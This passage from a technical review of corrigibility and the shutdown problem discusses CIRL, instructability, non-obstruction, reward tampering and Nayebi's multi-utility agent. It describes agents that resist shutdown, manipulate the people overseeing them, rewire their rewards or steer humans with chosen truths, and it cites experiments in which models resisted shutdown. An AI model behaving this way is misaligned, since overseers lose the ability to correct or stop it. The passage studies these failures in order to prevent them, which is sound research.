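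- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever E[U | what she observes] < E[U_{S=0} | what she observes], where U_{S=0} is her utility if the agent shuts down. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. The agent must ensure with probability 1 that she is vigilant.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Caution rules out some harms that vigilance and obedience allow. Suppose a chatbot holds the only copy of a user's medical records. Keeping it running is worth −3 to her because it wastes her day, but shutting it down is worth −5 because she would lose the records. She counts as vigilant because she has no reason to ask for shutdown, and the chatbot is obedient because it would shut down if she asked. She is still worse off than if she had never used it.

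Any policy that meets all three requirements is beneficial. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human asks for shutdown and the agent obeys. In all other cases, the policy does at least as well as shutdown. It therefore does at least as well on average, and caution requires the value of shutdown to be at least 0. But the policy need not be useful, since an agent that always shuts down meets the requirements if shutting down is harmless.

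The chatbot that respects and obeys is instructable, but the one that manipulates and inverts fails the obedience condition. Surprisingly, the second chatbot's users still count as vigilant, because the test applies to the agent's whole policy, under which the chatbot already shuts down for every user who needs it to.

Instructability covers the requirements in Soares and colleagues' definition that the agent assist with shutdown, keep the switch working and ensure that its subagents shut down too, but it only partly covers manipulation. The agent can't use threats or deception to escape a shutdown the human needs, but it may influence her in other ways if she benefits overall. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Their definition concerns behaviour rather than intentions, which makes it easier to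 test. It also applies to an agent and a human together, so an agent may be instructable with an attentive engineer but not with a tired one.

### Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Because nobody can supervise an agent all the time, a shutdown aligned agent must shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what she observes, whether or not she asks. Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and any shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial. Both chatbots are shutdown aligned.

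Carey and Everitt distinguish them by formalising Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction. We change the human's utility function, and her behaviour accordingly, but keep the agent's policy the same. The policy is non-obstructive if it still does at least as well for her as shutdown. Suppose a user comes to care only about whether the chatbot obeys her. The policy that inverts her requests now gives her −1 every time, while shutdown would give her 0, so this chatbot obstructs her even though it is aligned.

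They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that keeps the human vigilant. To show that even rare disobedience fails the test, they take a policy that disobeys in some situation and construct a human who minds that disobedience enormously. The situation may be one that would never arise with the original human. The result doesn't require the agent to be cautious, because the test compares the policy with shutdown, and an agent can pass by making shutdown terrible.

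Non-obstruction is a stronger condition than the narrow corrigibility that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim for their pragmatic robot. Their guarantee assumes that the human signals in the way the robot expects, while non-obstruction also covers a human who keeps the same goal but expresses it differently.

### What CIRL satisfies

The CIRL agent in a shutdown problem chooses D₁ and D₂ to maximise E[U]. Carey and Everitt prove that it is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

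- by the time of D₂, it knows θ exactly;
- D₂ determines whether it shuts down;
- the human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better;
- it knows everything that she has observed.

An agent that knows what the human wants and what she has seen can work out whether shutdown is better for her. Since it maximises her utility, it shuts down if that is better.

A second theorem says when alignment leads to weak instructability, in which the agent has to obey only the requests that the human really makes. An aligned policy is weakly instructable if

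- it does not always shut down;
- D₂ determines whether it shuts down;
- it is uncertain, in that if she might ask for shutdown or fail to be vigilant, then no observation lets the agent rule out that shutdown is better for her;
- it is cautious.

An agent this uncertain can shut down at the right times only if it ensures that the human can tell it when to shut down, and then obeys.

The two theorems' conditions are hard to satisfy together, since one requires the agent to know θ and the other requires it to remain unsure. An agent that knows θ and everything the human observed can tell in each case whether shutdown is better. It could then satisfy the uncertainty condition only if shutdown were better in every case, but then an aligned agent would always shut down, which the second theorem excludes. So the two sets of conditions can hold together only if the human is always vigilant and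 never asks for shutdown. Carey and Everitt say only that the assumptions hold in restricted circumstances. The objection from fully updated deference also applies here, because the knowledge the agent needs to be aligned removes its reason to rely on instructions.

The running example of the assistant and its owner shows how strict the definitions are. Suppose the assistant correctly believes that a project has a 90% chance of being good, and hears the owner's order before it chooses.

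| Owner's error rate | Obedient | Owner vigilant | Aligned | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| 10% | Yes | No | No | 7.9 |
| 20% | No | No | No | 7 |

Shutting down is always worth 0, so the assistant is cautious in every row. If the owner's error rate is above 0, she sometimes says "go" to a bad project, so she is not vigilant. An assistant that follows her is then not aligned, although it benefits her in all three rows.

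### Trusting the wrong model of manipulation

Carey and Everitt construct an example in which CIRL does worse than shutting down. A human has one of three equally likely preferences, 0, 1 or 2, and the agent has an action to match each. Action 0 is shutting down. The averages in the paper fit a payoff of 0 for shutting down and, for either of the other actions, +1 if it matches the human's preference and −1 if it doesn't.

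Left alone, she reports her preference accurately. If the agent manipulates her, her report changes in a predictable way. The manipulation must also bring some small benefit of its own, since the agent would otherwise have no reason to bother. The agent considers two models of her:

- manipulation moves her report up one step (0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0);
- manipulation moves her report up two steps (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 0, and 2 becomes 1).

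According to the paper's text, the second human is accurate even under manipulation, but according to the caption, manipulation changes her request differently. The policy given for her works only if the shift is two steps, so this section uses that version.

An agent that trusts the one-step model manipulates her and then undoes a shift of one step. If that model is right, it always matches her preference and also gets the benefit of the manipulation. If the shift is really two steps, this happens:

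| She wants | She reports | The agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shutdown) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (shuts down) | 0 |

Ignoring the small benefit, the average is −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says averages 2/3 under either model, because it doesn't need to know how manipulation would distort her report. Her preferences are the same in both models, yet the CIRL agent obstructs her when only her way of reporting them changes.

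This happens only when the agent is very confident. If the manipulation is worth 0.1, the agent gains from it only when it is more than 92.5% sure which model is right. A less confident agent would leave her alone and do as she says. The example also favours obedience by assuming that she is perfectly accurate when the agent leaves her alone, which real people aren't.

### Constrained optimisation

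Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that turns the definition into constraints. The agent maximises a task reward, but only over policies that are obedient and cautious and ensure vigilance with probability 1. If any such policy exists, the algorithm returns an instructable one.

Vigilance and caution both refer to U, so designers need the human's true utility function to state the constraints. If they had it, they could build an agent that maximises U, and instructions would matter much less. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people when designers get U wrong, and an algorithm that takes U as an input can't do that.

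Designers might approximate the constraints instead. To help the human be vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of her, or the agent could learn to spell out the consequences of its plans. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could approximate caution without requiring anyone to know exactly what she values. The obedience constraint doesn't refer to U, but it needs a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network, where switching off suddenly is dangerous, or for one that has outsourced its work to other systems.

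Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases because vigilance must hold with probability 1. In the running example with an error rate of 10%, the only policy that meets the constraints is to shut down every time, unless the assistant can first eliminate the owner's errors. Always shutting down would give her 0 instead of 7.9. Any practical version would have to accept some lapses in vigilance, and the equivalence with non-obstruction would no longer hold.

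### Ignoring changes to the learning process

Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, suggest a fallback that changes how the agent plans. Suppose the overconfident assistant, which is 99% sure a project is good when the true chance is 50%, has one project today and another tomorrow. The owner intends to replace its learning process overnight, and the new process will cancel tomorrow's project. The assistant can prevent this by giving up 1 unit of reward.

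An assistant that foresees the effect of the replacement expects a loss of 9.7, so it gives up the 1 to prevent the replacement. The proposed assistant plans as though its present learning process will still be choosing tomorrow, so in its plan the replacement makes no difference and preventing it would waste the 1. The diagram it plans with has no path from today's action through tomorrow's learning process to a reward.

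Everitt and colleagues first develop this idea for agents that ignore changes to their reward function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent neither avoids the user who will correct it nor steps on the tiles that hold its reward settings. It ends up collecting diamonds, as intended. But if others could read its reward function, the agent might have an incentive to change that function to convince them it will cooperate.

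An agent that plans on a false assumption can also waste effort. It may move rocks into the goal area and later have to take them out to make room for diamonds. Whether an agent plans this way may be an accident of training. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, may naturally produce agents that ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, may produce agents that take them into account.

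This is a partial repair by the definitions in *Human Control*. The owner can correct the assistant tonight, but today's project goes ahead even if she says "stop", because nothing in the design makes the assistant obey her. She also has to notice for herself that something is wrong, since the assistant has no particular reason to keep her vigilant.

### Ranking separate objectives

Nayebi argues that no single reward function can make an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards, and the environments have three features. A shutdown action yields 0 reward from then on. A "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one. Some catastrophic states earn a positive reward because the designers' reward function is flawed. The agent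 therefore resists shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing, rewires itself whenever it can, and enters catastrophic states if they lead to enough reward.

This result is weaker evidence against CIRL than it may seem. An agent that values the signal it will receive has an incentive to rewire, but a CIRL agent judges outcomes by θ, which no action in its diagram can change. The other two problems can affect CIRL when its prior or reward function is wrong.

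The agent that Nayebi proposes instead has five utilities, in this order of priority:

1. deference, worth +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. truthfulness, worth +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved;
5. the task reward, which lies between −B and B.

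The agent maximises a weighted sum in which the gaps between the weights stop task reward from making up for disobedience, lies or a large impact. If B is 20 and the impact penalty is always either 0 or 1, the weights 84, 50, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy his conditions. If the agent then acts without the human, it loses 2 × 84 = 168 on deference. It could gain at most 165 elsewhere, from 2 × 42 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 2 × 20 for the task.

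The difference comes from the first two utilities, which depend on how the agent treats the human's control over it. It can't come from splitting the objective into five parts, because a weighted sum is still a single number. Thorstad discusses a theorem of Elliott Thornley's that helps explain why the first two utilities matter. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, as long as the results are the same. A CIRL agent meets this assumption unless the human cares about the interference itself, but the agent with five utilities does not.

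This design makes the overconfident assistant defer. With an owner who errs 5% of the time, that assistant expected to gain only 0.3 by acting without her, which is too little to outweigh a loss of 168. The owner now averages 4.25 instead of −5.

But deference doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. Nayebi proves this with an example in which the agent's action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and then does harm with her permission. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless on average, whereas Carey and Everitt's definition makes the agent responsible for both conditions.

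The agent can also steer her while being truthful. Among true statements with equally low impact, it picks whichever leads to the most task reward, given how she is likely to respond. If the task reward is faulty, the agent may choose the truths most likely to win her approval.

The proof allows for errors in the learned utilities and in planning. With the weights above, the probability that the agent acts without permission, lies or has an avoidable impact in one round is at most 5/3 times the combined error, so a combined error of 0.03 allows failures in up to 5% of cases. Over several rounds, larger weights are enough only if the discount factor is below 1/2. At 1/2 or above, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards. A discount factor of 1/2 already reduces a reward three steps away to an eighth of its value, so an agent that makes long plans would need this clipping.

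He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. This matters if attackers can overwrite the agent's utilities. It is feasible to check whether the agent stays corrigible over a limited number of steps.

*Corrigibility Transformation* keeps a single reward but changes what the agent is rewarded for. The agent looks only one step ahead. Whether it accepts or rejects shutdown, it receives the long-run reward it predicts it would earn by rejecting, plus a bonus of 8 if it accepts. Accepting therefore earns 8 more than rejecting, however much work is left. In one grid experiment, agents with this reward accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, and they reached their goal in every run when both ways of triggering a shutdown were disabled. Agents that received a large fixed reward for shutting down accepted in 9% of runs.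 The method addresses whether the agent obeys a shutdown request, but it still relies on the human to make the request at the right time.

### Benefit or obedience?

One could object that obedience matters only as a means to what people want from agents, which is to benefit from them. Carey and Everitt partly agree, since they define a solution to the shutdown problem as a beneficial policy. They also warn that users may make harmful requests, which designers have to limit. If an owner errs often, an agent with an accurate model can do better for her by overruling her, as in the running example and the simulations by Milli and colleagues.

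Thorstad argues that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. He considers only cases in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. We might want the agent to bring about its own shutdown in those cases, so he drops the requirement that it should not. The five-utility agent would lose points for switching itself off in such an emergency without asking, while a CIRL agent that recognised the danger would switch itself off at once.

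He also objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and doubts that anyone has shown the danger justifies it. Simple measures sometimes reduce resistance to shutdown. In Schlatter and colleagues' maths experiments, where nothing serious was at stake, telling models to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

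Obedience helps because the agent may be mistaken about U, but such mistakes also distort the agent's own estimate of the benefit. In the running example, suppose the owner errs 5% of the time and the assistant is 99% sure that a project is good. If that confidence is justified, making the assistant defer leaves the owner 0.3 worse off on average. If the true chance that the project is good is 50%, it leaves her 9.25 better off. Designers should prefer the obedient assistant if they see more than about a 3% chance that it is overconfident in this way. If the owner errs 30% of the time, that threshold rises to 34%.
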